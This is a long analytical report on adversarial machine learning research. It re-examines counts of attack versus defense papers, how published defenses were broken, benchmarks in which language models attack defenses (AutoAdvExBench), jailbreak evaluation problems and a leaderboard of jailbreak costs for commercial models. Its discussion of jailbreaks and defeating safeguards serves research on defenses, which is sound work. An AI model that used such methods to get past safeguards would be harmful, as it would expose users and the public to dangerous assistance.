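| Anti-facial-recognition tools | 48 | 13 | 3.7 |
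| Gradient leakage in federated learning | 40 | 14 | 2.9 |
| Speech and speaker recognition | 39 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Machine learning security in general | 40 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Gradient inversion in federated learning | 50 | 28 | 1.8 |
| Side effects of defenses | 78 | 60 | 1.3 |
| Copying models from users' devices | 30 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Quantum machine learning | 28 | 26 | 1.1 |
| Explainable machine learning under attack | 50 | 68 | 0.7 |
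| Jailbreak guardrails | 35 | 58 | 0.6 |
| Certified robustness | 19 | 162 | 0.1 |
| Differentially private linear models | 0 | 31 | 0 |

Zhang writes that 11 of the 16 cite more attacks than defenses, but by these counts it is 12.

The ratio of attack papers to defense papers cited in an SoK paper mostly depends on its topic. Zhang notes that the five most attack-heavy SoK papers are each about one class of attack, while most of the defense-heavy ones are about a kind of protection. Because reviews cite work on their own topic, the overall ratio depends on which topics happened to get an SoK paper.

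### How much one review matters

Two of the 16 reviews together account for more than a quarter of all the entries. Suya and colleagues' review of black-box attacks raises the ratio of attack papers to defense papers, while Li and colleagues' review of certified robustness, which covers defenses that come with a proof, lowers it.

With repeats included, the table lists 787 attacks and 563 defenses, a ratio of 1.40. Removing repeats lowers the ratio to 1.24 because the SoK papers overlap more on attacks, where repeats make up 18% of entries, than on defenses, where they make up 8%. Part of the overlap on attacks probably comes from the two reviews of federated learning, which cover nearly the same attacks. Part may also come from the concentration of citations on a few famous attacks.

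The next table leaves out one or both of the large reviews. The last column gives a range because the published totals don't show which papers the reviews share.

| SoK papers included | Ratio with repeats | Ratio without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Without Suya and colleagues | 1.10 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Without Li and colleagues | 1.92 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Without either | 1.51 | 1.1 to 1.7 |

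If no other SoK paper cites the 172 black-box attacks, leaving out that one review turns an attack majority into a small defense majority. Some of the 172 surely appear in other SoK papers, so the true value is within the range, but 1.24 is not a stable estimate.

The median ratio among the SoK papers, which is less sensitive to such extremes, is 1.8. This supports Zhang's view that the typical review in this sample leans toward attacks. However, the median describes only the reviews, and a review of 31 papers counts as much as one of 181.

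### Why the other surveys average 2.15

Zhang also counted attack and defense papers in a second group of surveys and reported a mean ratio of 2.15. The text mentions 21 surveys, but the appendix lists 24. The 21 are probably those with an attack count, since three of the 24 have only a defense count. Another five have only an attack count, which leaves 16 with both.

The mean uses 15 of those 16. It omits a survey of machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The survey has 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers, a ratio of 0.21, but the appendix leaves its ratio blank without explanation. Including it lowers the mean to 2.03.

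The larger problem is that averaging ratios favors whichever side is in the numerator. If one survey covered 40 attacks and 10 defenses, and another covered 10 attacks and 40 defenses, the combined totals would be equal, but the attack-to-defense ratios would be 4 and 0.25, which average 2.125. The mean is skewed toward attacks because a survey's ratio can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero.

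Inverting the ratio changes the average considerably. In the same 15 surveys, the mean number of defense papers per attack paper is 0.76, which corresponds to 1.31 attack papers per defense paper, well below 2.15.

Several other ways of summarizing the surveys are at least as reasonable:

| Method | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|
| Mean of 15 ratios, as published | 2.15 |
| Median of the same 15 ratios | 1.81 |
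| All papers in those 15 surveys, added together | 1.68 |
| All papers in the 16 surveys with both counts | 1.45 |
| Mean attack count divided by mean defense count | 1.43 |

The last row uses Zhang's published means of 41.81 attack papers and 29.32 defense papers. These means cover slightly different groups of surveys, because 21 surveys have an attack count and 19 have a defense count. Still, most of the drop from 2.15 comes from adding up papers instead of averaging ratios, and most of the rest comes from the omitted unlearning survey.

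These surveys contain around 1.4 to 1.7 attack papers for each defense paper. The median better describes a typical survey. The published mean overstates the imbalance by either measure.

### Differences between venues

Zhang's count is more informative when broken down by where the cited papers appeared. Security venues lean toward attacks, and the main machine learning conferences lean slightly toward defenses:

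| Venue | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|
| **All security venues** (189 to 90) | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| **All AI venues** (332 to 297) | 1.12 |
| AAAI, a general AI conference | 0.71 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| CVPR | 4.64 |
| ICCV | 10.00 |
| ECCV | 17.00 |
| **Preprints and all other venues** (123 to 131) | 0.94 |

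The last row shows the totals minus the security and AI venues. So in this sample, the attack majority comes entirely from security and AI venues. Among the AI venues, it seems to come from computer vision.

The high ratios at the vision conferences are based on very few defense papers. A ratio of 17.00 probably means 17 attacks and one defense, and 10.00 probably means ten and one. A second defense paper would cut either ratio in half. CVPR's 4.64 is more reliable because it requires at least 51 attacks and 11 defenses. If the actual counts are these minimums, the three vision conferences have 78 attacks and 13 defenses, and the other AI venues have 254 attacks and 284 defenses, a ratio of 0.89.

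Zhang suggests that attacks became the standard way for vision researchers to expose weaknesses, while defenses struggled to gain lasting credibility. A simpler possibility is that many of these papers came from the review by Suya and colleagues, since black-box attacks are a popular subject at vision conferences. Checking the venue label for each SoK paper could settle this, and Zhang has put the dataset online.

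### A growing gap is not a growing ratio

Attack papers have outnumbered defense papers in Zhang's sample since about 2016, with the largest gap in 2021. But the gap grows with the field even if the ratio stays the same. If a field goes from 10 attack papers and 8 defense papers a year to 100 and 80, the gap becomes ten times as large while the ratio stays at 1.25. Papers of both kinds increased rapidly as the gap widened, so the wider gap alone is not evidence that the field shifted further toward attacks.

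The gap narrows after 2022, which Zhang attributes to the time it takes to write and publish an SoK paper. That delay may also exclude more defenses than attacks, since defensive work, as Zhang observes, tends to come later, in response to attacks. A bibliography that ends in 2023 would then include many attacks whose defenses came out in 2024.

### Papers that are both attack and defense

Many papers, such as Mądry and colleagues' from 2017, aren't clearly about either attack or defense. Under Zhang's rule, such a paper is classified by its main contribution and is excluded from the count if neither attack nor defense dominates.

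Two reviews show how much this choice can matter. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covered more than 80 papers and classified 54% as attack, 35% as defense and 11% as both. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) found 53 papers, of which 48 present attacks and 8 present defenses, so three must do both. The same papers give quite different ratios depending on what happens to the overlap:

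| Treatment of papers that do both | Poisoning | Autonomous driving |
|---|---|---|
| Count them on both sides | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Leave them out | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Count them as attacks | 1.9 | 9.6 |
| Count them as defenses | 1.2 | 5.6 |

Three papers are enough to move the driving ratio from 5.6 to 9.6, because there are so few defenses to begin with.

Some researchers avoid the problem by allowing several labels. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) gives each method every category label that applies, on the grounds that a single dominant label would hide combinations. This describes the papers better, but the percentages no longer add up to 100%, and anyone calculating a ratio still has to decide how to count papers with more than one label.

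The ratio also depends on how developed a defense must be to count. *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud*, a systematic review of attacks on models hosted by cloud services, found 19 articles focused on attacks and 12 that presented defenses. Six of the 12 developed a defense against a particular attack, while the other six only discussed or outlined a strategy. The ratio is 1.6 if all 12 count and 3.2 if only the developed defenses do.

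Apruzzese and colleagues also had to decide how to classify security papers that mainly propose a system for another task. They labeled these as attack papers because the systems weren't mainly designed to withstand attacks. Leaving them out would be just as reasonable, since their main contribution is neither an attack nor a defense.

### Tools that protect people from facial recognition

Anti-facial-recognition tools alter photographs or a person's appearance so that a system can't identify the person. Zhang counts them as attacks because they use offensive methods to defeat a model. This fits both the labeling rule and this report's definition of an attack paper. But people usually use these tools to protect their privacy, and the "defense" papers that counter them help systems identify people anyway.

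*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) is subtitled "Reframing the Adversary as an Ally", and these tools are an obvious example. The technique alone doesn't determine who benefits, since Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames could help a protester avoid face recognition or help an impostor fool it.

Classifying these tools differently could remove most of the imbalance. The SoK paper on them contributes up to 48 attack papers and 13 defense papers. If all 48 protect people and none appears in another SoK paper, moving them to the defense side changes Zhang's totals to 596 attack papers and 566 defense papers, a ratio of 1.05. Also moving the 13 defense papers to the attack side gives a ratio of 1.10.

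Labeling papers by technique is still the better way to measure what researchers know how to do to models. Labeling them by who benefits would require judging every paper's purpose, and many attacks aren't designed for a particular user. But Zhang's paper is about whether the field does enough to protect against harm, and for that question, counting a privacy tool as an attack is odd.

The totals are sensitive to ordinary labeling errors too. Moving 63 of the 1,162 papers, or about 5%, from attack to defense would make the two sides equal. Zhang doesn't report how often independent readers agreed on the labels. Random mistakes in both directions would mostly cancel out, but always giving the same label to a borderline type of paper could skew the totals.

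### What a bibliography leaves out

Zhang's sample covers AI security in general, including privacy attacks, model theft and jailbreaks. It also reflects what reviewers chose to cite. Zhang acknowledges both limits, describes the count as a first step and recommends classifying a much larger collection of papers, for example from the computer science database DBLP.

Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) found that most of the relevant papers at machine learning conferences were about defenses, but their survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, emphasizes attacks. Counting the methods it discusses would probably overstate the share of attack papers at those conferences.

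Reviews of particular applications are also biased because they usually leave out general defenses. A review of autonomous driving would include an attack on stop signs, but usually not a general method of adversarial training that might help against it. The autonomous driving SoK includes only defenses designed for the attacks it covers, although it notes that general ones exist and often fail against attacks in the physical world. Its ratio of 6 to 1 is a fair measure of specialized defenses in that area, but not of all the defenses a car maker could try. The same SoK gives a much lower ratio for drone security, a neighboring area, with 51% attacks and 49% defenses.

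### Counts of adversarial example papers alone

Akhtar and colleagues provide the best independent count of papers on the narrower subject. They searched six leading vision and machine learning venues for titles containing "adversarial", "attack" or "defense", and kept papers directly about adversarial attacks or defenses. They found more than 400 papers published over about three years. Defenses made up around 74% of those at machine learning venues and 40% of those at vision venues.

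Some of the remaining papers may be neither attacks nor defenses, so these shares imply at most 0.35 attacks per defense at machine learning venues and at most 1.5 at vision venues. Zhang also found more attacks per defense in vision than in machine learning, but both of Zhang's ratios are much higher, probably because Akhtar and colleagues looked for every paper at the venues, while Zhang counted only those that SoK papers had cited.

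The title search also misses some papers, such as defense papers whose titles use only terms like "certified robustness", and attack papers like "DeepFool". It seems more likely to miss defense papers, because "robust" was not among the search terms, so the true share of defenses may be even higher.

Security conferences have the opposite balance. Of the 88 papers from 2019 to 2021 that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 64 focus on attacks and 24 on defenses, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. Leaving out the six evasion papers that mainly propose a system for another task lowers the ratio to 2.4 to 1. These counts don't depend on citations, and both ratios fall within Zhang's range of 1.95 to 3.50 for the same conferences. The attack majority at these conferences is the most reliable result in this area, though only about half of the 88 papers are about adversarial examples.

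| Count | Subject | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and colleagues, machine learning venues | Adversarial examples | At most 0.35 |
| Akhtar and colleagues, vision venues | Adversarial examples | At most 1.5 |
| Apruzzese and colleagues, security conferences | All attacks on machine learning | 2.7 |
| Autonomous driving SoK | Mostly altered surroundings and sensor signals | 6.0 |

These figures allow a rough estimate for the leading conferences around 2018 to 2021. Akhtar and colleagues report that machine learning and vision venues published papers on the subject at nearly the same rate. If each group published 200, there would be 228 defense papers and at most 172 attack papers. Security conferences add 46 evasion papers. If these have the same mix of attacks and defenses as all 88 papers, the totals rise to about 240 defenses and 205 attacks. The ratio of attacks to defenses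 is then at most 0.85, so the security conferences published too few papers to reverse the defense majority.

The surveys of adversarial examples in Zhang's appendix are too few and too different to confirm or refute this:

| Survey | Attacks | Defenses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition (2020) | 27 | 45 | 0.60 |
| Physical attacks on surveillance (2023) | 25 | 7 | 3.57 |
| Physical attacks on camera-based systems (2023) | 94 | Not given | |
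| Physical attacks in computer vision (2024) | 86 | Not given | |
| Physical attacks and defenses in vision (2026) | 56 | 31 | 1.81 |

Four of the five surveys cover attacks in the physical world, where researchers have published few defenses. The fifth has a broader scope and includes more defenses than attacks, as one would expect from the conference estimate.

One large set of papers appears to contradict the claim that defense papers are the majority. A language model sorted through the roughly 10,000 arXiv papers behind *AutoAdvExBench* and selected 1,652 that might be about defenses, using instructions loose enough to let in a fair number that weren't. If all 10,000 papers had been relevant and most were about defenses, it should have selected more than 5,000.

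The low number has several possible explanations. Many of the 10,000 papers may not have been about adversarial examples, since the first filter was deliberately simple. The language model may have missed defenses described as training methods or theory. Papers outside the leading conferences may also include a much larger share of attacks. The published figures don't show which of these explanations apply, and nobody has counted the attacks among the other 8,400 or so papers, so we can't calculate a ratio of attack papers to defense papers from these figures.

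Running one classifier with a written rule over Carlini's list would be the obvious way to settle the ratio, but papers would still be an awkward unit for comparing the two sides. *AutoAdvExBench* points out that adversarial training has dozens of variants with only minor differences, so 50 defense papers may contain far fewer than 50 distinct defenses. A single attack paper, by contrast, often covers several defenses, because researchers rarely regard breaking one as enough for a publication. Well-known attack papers have each attacked eight, nine, ten or thirteen defenses.

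## Whether more papers brought stronger defenses

The best image classifiers resist adversarial examples much better than they did in 2018, but most of that improvement came while the field was still small. Researchers who retested other published defenses broke nearly all of them.

### Re-evaluations of published defenses

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner attacked ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten. A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined the defenses at the ICLR 2018 conference. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini wrote that the vast majority of them did nothing to improve robustness.

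Carlini expected newer defenses to do better. To find out, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen defenses from the previous two years of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, choosing ones that looked interesting and used a variety of strategies. They broke all thirteen. Earlier papers had often shown only that existing attacks failed. Ten of these thirteen included an adaptive attack, but the adaptive attacks were too weak.

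The defenses failed for much the same reason as those from 2018. They made the gradient useless to standard attacks but didn't eliminate the adversarial examples. Rounding pixel values before classification, for example, means that a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, but an attacker can still find adversarial examples by calculating the gradient with a smooth approximation of the rounding step. This problem was well known by 2020, and the papers included long arguments that their defenses avoided it, but Carlini concluded that they didn't.

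The thirteen were not a random sample, so their failure rate doesn't apply to defenses in general. People who specialize in breaking defenses may pick ones that look breakable, and researchers rarely publish unsuccessful attacks. Even in a random sample, thirteen failures out of thirteen would be compatible with a true failure rate of 79%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time. By 2024 Carlini had helped break more than 30 published defenses, but that is only about 2% of the 1,652 possible defense papers that *AutoAdvExBench* found on arXiv.

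Some recent failures have been very basic. Carlini's *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) describes a defense accepted by the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Changing one line of code cut its accuracy to 0%. The developers sent two revised versions, and a one-line change broke each of those too.

The paper's own results should have raised suspicion. It reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray square, because no pixel is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. The classifier can then only guess among ten digits, so its accuracy is at most about 10%. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%), which means its attack was weaker than leaving the images unchanged.

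### How many defenses outsiders can check

*AutoAdvExBench* gives a rough idea of how much of the literature anyone can re-test. The researchers who built it started with ten years of arXiv papers and narrowed them down to defenses that they could run:

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| arXiv papers collected | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial examples | Just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about defenses | 1,652 |
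| Definitely defenses, with public code, and different from one another | 211 |
| Code that ran | 46 |

At the last stage, 165 of the 211 defenses (78%) still didn't run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. These problems don't mean that a defense is bad, but they make it hard to test.

The drop from 1,652 to 211 papers is harder to interpret because some papers had no public code, others weren't about defenses, and the researchers left out near-duplicates. The count of 46 therefore doesn't give a fair estimate of the share of defenses that work as software, though 46 out of 211 is a reasonable guess for defenses with public code.

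The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations for language models to attack, and the researchers added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course. A defense counts as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy to less than half the normal level. The best published results come from the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from July 2025, and the figures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 come from an earlier version:

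| AI system | Simplified defenses broken | Real-world defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of systems | 87% | 37% |

The other 63% of real-world defenses aren't necessarily robust. Sonnet 3.7 couldn't convert 20 of the 51 implementations into a form it could attack, and no model in the earlier version broke any of the 16 that used an old release of TensorFlow. The simplified defenses implement real ideas from the literature in cleaner code, so the gap between the columns mostly reflects messy software.

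There seem to be no published results for newer models. AI systems have become much better at working with unfamiliar code since mid-2025, so they would probably break more than 37% now. The 2025 attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. At those prices, re-testing every defense whose code runs would be feasible.

### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training has a better record. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models on CIFAR-10, the set of small color photographs that Mądry and colleagues used. Its main list uses AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, which can change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. RobustBench restricts entries to keep out defenses that only hinder gradient-based attacks.

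Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. The table shows the best score among the models published each year. The last column leaves out models whose training used extra photographs or computer-generated images:

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Best without extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 57.1% |
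| 2021 | 66.6% | 57.7% |
| 2022 | 65.8% | 58.0% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 57.1% |
| 2024 | At least 72.1% | 58.1% |

The 72.1% comes from a method that modifies an already trained network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a different model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, at the top of the list, so the current record is probably somewhat higher. That record may not be recent, because *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on the list, published from 2018 to 2024. Either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting models.

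Since 2018, the best model's error rate under attack has halved, from 56% to 28%. The best model's accuracy on ordinary images also rose, from 87% in 2018 to 93% in 2023. An undefended network classifies about 95% of ordinary images correctly and none under attack.

This progress didn't keep pace with the number of papers. By the end of 2019, when Carlini's list had a little over 1,000 entries, the best score had risen by 15.5 percentage points. It rose another 12.5 points by mid-2024, when the list would have had roughly 10,000 entries if researchers posted eight papers a day after 2019.

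Points are harder to gain at higher scores, so the share of errors removed is a fairer comparison. The best model of 2019 made 28% fewer errors than the best of 2018, and the best model of 2024 made 31% fewer than the best of 2019. The second improvement was similar in size but took five years instead of one, and about nine times as many papers. Many of those papers presented attacks or dealt with other kinds of data, so the comparison can't measure what a typical defense paper contributed.

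More data explains much of the later gain. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the two leading models of 2023 were also trained on 50 million generated ones. Without extra images, the best score rose by only one point between 2020 and 2024. Discovering that generated images help was useful research, but it didn't require thousands of papers.

Newer defenses also weren't reliably better than older ones. In a 2024 version of the list, 19 of the 93 later models scored below the 2018 model. Several of the 19 were designed for faster training, smaller networks or provable robustness, which may justify a lower score. But four scored below 2%, and two of those came from papers at leading conferences.

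Even the scores on RobustBench are upper bounds on a model's true robustness. One 2021 model scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, which would have stood as the record for two more years, but its score fell to 64.2% when testers added adversarial examples made against a related model.

### Defenses that come with a proof

A better attack can't lower a defense's certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and has been proven to keep labeling correctly under any change within the allowed size.

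These scores have also improved but remain much lower. A 2020 model on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.2% at the usual budget of 8/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports a highest figure of 40.4% for that budget, from a method called SortNet. SortNet classifies only 54.8% of ordinary images correctly, a large loss of accuracy in exchange for its proofs.

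Progress is clearer for smaller changes. For changes of up to 2/255, the new method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* certifies 65.1% of images. Interval bound propagation, an older method that calculates the range of values each layer of a network can produce, certifies 56.0%. At 8/255, the new method's lead shrinks to about half a percentage point.

*LipNeXt* (2026) scales up another approach, which limits how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. Its networks have up to a billion parameters and beat earlier methods on nearly every measure tested. When the researchers enlarged the network further and trained it on generated images, its ordinary accuracy kept rising but its certified accuracy fell. Larger networks and more data may therefore help certified defenses less than they helped adversarial training.

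### Are the problems getting harder?

Slow progress on small images is worrying because they were supposed to be the easy case. In the talk *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini compared six years of research on adversarial examples with three years of progress in image generation and called the adversarial example work "less impressive". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field has moved on to language models without solving the simpler problem, and that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

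They first argue that there is no formal definition of a harmful answer to a jailbreak, and usually no limit like ε on what the attacker can write. Two researchers can therefore test the same defense and disagree about whether it failed.

The strongest attacks are also harder to find for text than for images. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow a gradient, but text consists of separate words and symbols. Rando and colleagues point out that human experts still found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. This hurts defenders too, because adversarial training depends on generating strong attacks automatically. Without them, developers mostly train models to resist attacks they already know about.

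Researchers often score the results by having another language model judge whether each answer is harmful. A defense could use the same judge as a filter, block every answer it flags, and get a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections, including that the old problem of small pixel changes was artificially narrow and that researchers are finally working on the security problems that matter. They accept that attacks on real systems can be worth publishing even when nobody can define harm precisely. But they think scientific progress requires narrower problems with clear rules, like the old one.

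Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers. A classifier must label guacamole "guacamole" but never give a cat that label, while a language model could refuse in every context to explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so a rule against one kind of answer is hard to enforce.

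The most important objection is that newer language models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues agree that typical attacks may now be less effective, but they see little improvement against the strongest ones.

Results published since then are mixed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested 12 published defenses for language models, and none withstood strong adaptive attacks. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, reported better results for some commercial models. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300.

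This is good evidence that developers can make attacks much harder, though it doesn't rule out easier attacks that FAR.AI didn't try. It is weaker evidence that the growing literature produced the improvement. FAR.AI tested the safeguards of commercial models, while the 12 failed defenses came from papers. Companies can combine several safeguards and change them after each new attack. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that these systems protect users, but warn that their complexity and secrecy make rigorous outside testing harder.

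## What the surge says about research incentives

Several well-known researchers on adversarial examples blame the field's slow progress on what it rewards. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. Getting started costs little, because the datasets and code are public and a single score measures success.
2. An attack has to succeed only once, while a defense has to hold everywhere.
3. Researchers gain nothing by breaking their own defense.
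4. Few reviewers can recognize a weak test.

If these premises are all true, the number of papers will grow faster than reliable knowledge. The evidence is strongest for the premises about testing and reviewing. It is weaker for the premise that attacks are easier to publish, since the leading machine learning conferences seem to favor defenses.

### An easy problem to work on

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found well over fifty defense papers that used almost the same rules. The attacker can change a random image by up to ε, and the score is the model's error rate on the changed images. Researchers don't have to study a real system or recruit human judges. Gilmer and colleagues thought the number of papers showed how much such clear rules help follow-up research.

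One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped make these rules popular in his 2014 paper with Shlens and Szegedy. The three had intended a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions optimized the score during training and did not seem to work under other rules.

Competitions made it even easier to enter the field. Google Brain ran one at NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS) to speed up research on attacks and defenses (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). It drew 107 defense teams, 91 non-targeted attacks and 65 targeted ones, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), which describes the winning defense. The method that won both attack tracks also became a paper, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017).

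Entrants had to release their code, so newcomers could start from the previous year's best work. Sharma and Le (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, report that entrants to a later contest with nearly identical rules did so. Sharma and Le won both of that contest's attack tracks.

Cheap entry can't be the whole explanation for the growth, though. Most research on image recognition uses public datasets and free code too.

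### Did the standard problem match real threats?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need changes that nobody could notice. They didn't find a convincing one. They also went through the threats that defense papers mentioned and asked what a sensible attacker would do instead:

| Threat in the literature | Easier or more useful option |
|---|---|
| Subtly altered stop sign | Cover the sign or knock it over |
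| Slightly altered malware | Rewrite the program freely, as long as it still works |
| Special glasses at a guarded entrance | Wear a disguise that also fools the guard |
| Subtly altered license plate | Use a glare spray, fake mud or a retractable cover |
| Altered check | Forge a check in the ordinary way |

Real attackers try to fool classifiers, but they often make large, obvious changes. For example, people who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate these changes.

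Gilmer and colleagues then tested the best defense for handwritten digits, the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, under looser rules. When the attacker could change background pixels by any amount, provided the digit stayed clear, accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, typically within about six tries, and required no knowledge of it.

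Many defenses also made the model less accurate on ordinary images, so an attacker could submit unaltered images until it got one wrong.

Goodfellow disagreed with some of this in the paper. He argued that ordinary test sets don't match real use either, and that designers should weigh errors on ordinary inputs and errors under attack by how often attackers are present. In one example, a defense was worth the loss in ordinary accuracy only if attackers who followed the standard rules were present at least 7.1% of the time. He also defended research on small changes to inputs as basic science that might help security later.

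That is a good reason to study the problem, but most of these papers didn't give it. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), an engineer's blog post on the paper, compares the field to someone searching for a key only under the streetlight. Every science simplifies, so choosing an easy problem doesn't prove that incentives were at fault. But incentives would help explain why so many people kept working on it after its limits were clear.

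### One success against many

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang argues that attack papers make "existential" claims and defense papers make "universal" ones. An attack paper needs to show only one case where a model fails, while a defense paper has to persuade readers that no attack within the rules will work, and usually that the model remains accurate and fast.

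Zhang finds the same imbalance at several stages of the work:

- **Novelty:** Every new model is a new target. The release of the GPT models set off a surge of papers on membership inference against language models, many of them with weak tests.
- **Evaluation:** Attacks that reconstruct private training data often look strongest under very favorable conditions, such as a training batch of a single example. Defenses have to work in realistic settings.
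- **Publication:** A surprising failure makes a clear story. A defense paper's main claim can collapse later, and the defense may also weaken some other protection.
- **Cost:** Researchers can copy a network through physical side channels, such as its power use, with off-the-shelf laboratory equipment. Preventing this may require new hardware.

Zhang adds that attacks keep their prestige longer than defenses. People often treat a new vulnerability as a lasting discovery even after the exploit stops working, but they see defenses as temporary repairs.

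These reasons are plausible, and Zhang supports them with examples from the SoK papers. But the data are counts of cited papers and don't include rejected papers or reviewers' scores, so they can't show directly that reviewers treat the two sides differently.

The technical imbalance itself is easier to demonstrate. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini explained what 70% accuracy under attack means to an attacker: try four times and one attempt will probably work. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

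1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

The NIPS 2017 contest scored each defense on its average accuracy over all attacks, which hid poor results against particular attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that the winner's accuracy fell to 11.8% against some of them. Another team's defense kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack, and this worst-case accuracy matters more for security than the average. The team's method also took little work, since it took the organizers' baseline model and randomly altered each image before classifying it.

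Attack papers that re-test published defenses don't seem to be easy or rewarding to write. Carlini said in the interview that papers he co-wrote had probably broken more image-classifier defenses than everyone else's papers combined. He attributed this to enjoying the work and getting to it before other people do. If breaking defenses were an easy way to build a career, he would have more competition. The field may therefore produce plenty of new attacks but too few papers that correct its mistakes.

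### How weak defenses get published

Carlini wrote in 2020 that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each recently received between 50 and 100 submissions proposing defenses. He gave three reasons why broken defenses kept passing review: testing a defense is hard, qualified reviewers are scarce, and researchers have no incentive to test their own work thoroughly.

Conferences rarely accept negative results, so a researcher who has spent six months building a defense can only lose by breaking it. Carlini didn't accuse anyone of cheating. Strong attacks take time to develop, and researchers struggle to find that time when nobody requires such attacks and the likely result is an unpublishable paper.

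An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that 100 groups each build a defense and only 10 of the defenses work. Careful groups run a strong test and give up if their defense fails. The others run a weak test that every defense passes. If the working defenses are spread evenly, the results are:

| Groups that test carefully | Defenses submitted | Of these, working |
|---|---|---|
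| None | 100 | 10% |
| Half | 55 | 18% |
| 90% | 19 | 53% |

Even when 90% of the groups are careful, almost half of the submitted defenses don't work, because the careful groups' failures never become papers.

The record suggests that many groups could have found the flaws in their defenses themselves. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that later tests often broke defenses with standard attacks that already existed when the defense came out. Gilmer and colleagues also noticed papers in which a defense did better against a stronger attacker. For example, a model might be more accurate against an attacker who accepts any wrong label than against one who needs a particular label, even though the first attacker has the easier job. A reviewer could spot this inconsistency from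 the paper's own results, and it usually means that the attack got stuck.

With so many submissions, some will miss the right reviewer. If a conference receives 75 defenses and each has a 95% chance of reaching someone who can spot a bad test, about four will not reach such a reviewer. The chance that at least one will not is 98%.

The shortage might not take much work to fix. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defense works. At that speed, testing all 150 to 300 defenses submitted to the three conferences would take 300 to 600 working days, or one to three experts working full time for a year. Few people are as fast as Carlini, and he would need working code for every paper. But the main obstacle seems to be that nobody has the job of testing defenses.

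### Why machine learning conferences publish so many defenses

Attack papers outnumber defense papers at security conferences, but defenses are more common at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, so attacks are probably not easier to publish everywhere. Zhang suggests that each research community has its own norms, but doesn't explain why machine learning reviewers are more open to defenses.

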